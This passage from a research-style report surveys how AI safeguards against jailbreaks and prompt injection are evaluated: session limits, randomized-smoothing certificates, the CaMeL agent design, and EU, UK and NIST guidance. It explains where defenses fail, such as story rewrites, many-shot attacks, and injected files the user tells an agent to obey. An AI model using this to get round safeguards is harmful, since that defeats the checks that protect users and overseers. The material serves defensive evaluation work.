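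The 75% figure is probably too high for attackers who know about the limit. It comes from recorded sessions of people who could keep trying, so it is in effect a static test of a new defense. Someone who knew that three flags would end the session could try more cautious prompts or open another account. How much the limit would affect honest users is also uncertain. The team built honest users' sessions by drawing at random from 60 legitimate requests written to look suspicious, but a real user with an unusual job might trigger the filter all day.

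A count of blocked requests can also leave out some of a defense's drawbacks. Adding strict security instructions to the prompt made replies shorter and changed their content even when the model refused nothing.

The cryptographic standard is better for a research paper that proposes a defense, since other people may use the defense in systems that don't limit attempts. It is also right for open-weight models, which people can attack on their own computers, and for harms so serious that even one success is unacceptable. Session limits don't help much against prompt injection, because a ban would lock out the victim instead of the attacker.

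For an online service with less serious risks, a company can reasonably count its limits as part of the defense if it tests those limits against people who try to get around them. It should still report results without the limits, because the difference shows how much the defense depends on enforcing them.

The example safety case from the AI Security Institute is a compromise between the two standards. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and a risk model estimates how many real attackers that effort would deter. This makes expert hours useful for a decision but adds assumptions about who the attackers are and when they give up. The institute also suggests testing components separately and combining the results, because testing them together is often impractical. Combining the results needs care, because separate tests made Alotaibi and Ahmed's six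 weaker safeguards look more effective as a set than they were.

### Guarantees from random changes

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even an attack with full access gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound because it is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including those not yet invented, can change the result.

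Randomized smoothing is the most scalable method for producing certificates. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. For images, the alteration is random noise. If the most common answer leads by a large enough margin, one can calculate a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. The method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which makes it impractical for large models.

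With text, the system can instead hide most of the words in each copy. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, and its certificate states how many tokens an attacker may change. A simplified example shows how the proof works. Suppose a harmful request has 20 words and each copy keeps five of them at random. If the attacker changes r words, the chance that a copy contains none of the changed words is

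C(20 − r, 5) / C(20, 5)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For two changed words, this is 55%, so the changes can affect at most 45% of copies. If the classifier labelled 98% of the original copies as harmful, at least 53% must still get that label, and the majority holds. For three changed words, the guaranteed share drops to 38%, and the proof no longer works.

Keeping only two words per copy would extend the guarantee to five changed words if the classifier still labelled 98% of copies correctly, but two words are rarely enough to recognize a harmful request. Strengthening the guarantee therefore tends to make the classifier less accurate.

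The limit on changed words excludes most attacks people use. An attacker who rewrites a request as a story changes nearly every word, and a many-shot attack adds hundreds of invented conversations. The certificate also guarantees only that small changes won't alter the classifier's answer, so if the classifier wrongly labels the original request harmless, it will label the slightly changed versions harmless too.

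Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defense that changes random characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses, has a certificate that applies if a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate with a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but the evidence for ε comes from two known attacks, GCG and PAIR. A new attack could have a much larger ε, so this certificate doesn't cover every attacker the way a proof about all changes up to a certain size does.

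### Guarantees from the design of an agent

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects agents by limiting what an injected instruction can affect, whether or not a model follows it. Nasr and colleagues left designs of this kind out of their tests. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an accountant's address in some notes and send her an invoice.

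1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the notes, extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. It can't use any tools or give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
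4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and blocks the action if the policy forbids it.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the notes. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The labels are meant to prevent this, for example through a rule that only approved people may receive invoices.

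The guarantee depends on the program and the policy rather than on how well the models resist persuasion, so in principle it should hold for models of any size. A weak planning model may still write bad programs. The guarantee is a better basis for a claim about future models than stable results across past ones.

CaMeL's security depends on its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but the agent became much less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attack success rates were between 0% and 6.4% for several models protected by CaMeL or DRIFT, another defense for agents, compared with at least 34.7% for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protected agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of ordinary tasks, so usefulness varied far more than security.

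CaMeL also requires developers to document the format of a tool's output, because the planning model has to write code that handles that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover some attacks. If the user tells the agent to read a file and do whatever it says, any instructions an attacker has put in the file become part of the task. One of the two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment made this way, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the text the judge checked for. CaMeL also can't stop a deceptive document from producing a misleading summary, since summarizing it involves no forbidden action.

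The interpreter could have its own weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### Does official guidance require the attacker's conditions?

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, comes closest to addressing what a claim about safety at scale may say, but it does so only in part. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

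Companies that sign the code agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking. When they test what a model can do, they must be as skilled at getting the most out of it as the people likely to misuse it. They report to the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored their evaluations, what access and resources the testers had, and what limitations their safeguards have. These reports should therefore contain much of a bounded claim, but the code doesn't require companies to give a failure rate for a stated level of access, knowledge and budget.

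The code is much more specific about theft of the model. Companies must name the attackers that their security should stop. One category is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have no prior access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar definition for jailbreaking would make companies' results easier to compare.

The code's rules on retesting come close to the practice described above. Companies must list foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold, and update their report if one occurs. Other grounds for an update include new tools, serious incidents and developments that undermine earlier tests. For their most capable models, companies must also update the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed.

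The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. It describes naming the attackers and assumptions as valuable but does not require it. It also recommends that developers have outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and that they repeat the assessment regularly as new jailbreaks appear.

Other recent guidance mostly concerns different kinds of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out, but it excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. It was produced by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST,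 presents a draft of voluntary guidance from January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks. A second NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), offers a general method for organizations to build tests around their own objectives.

Evaluators can use shared terms to state the attacker's conditions. NIST (2025) has published a classification of attacks on AI systems, with a glossary, intended as a common language for future standards.
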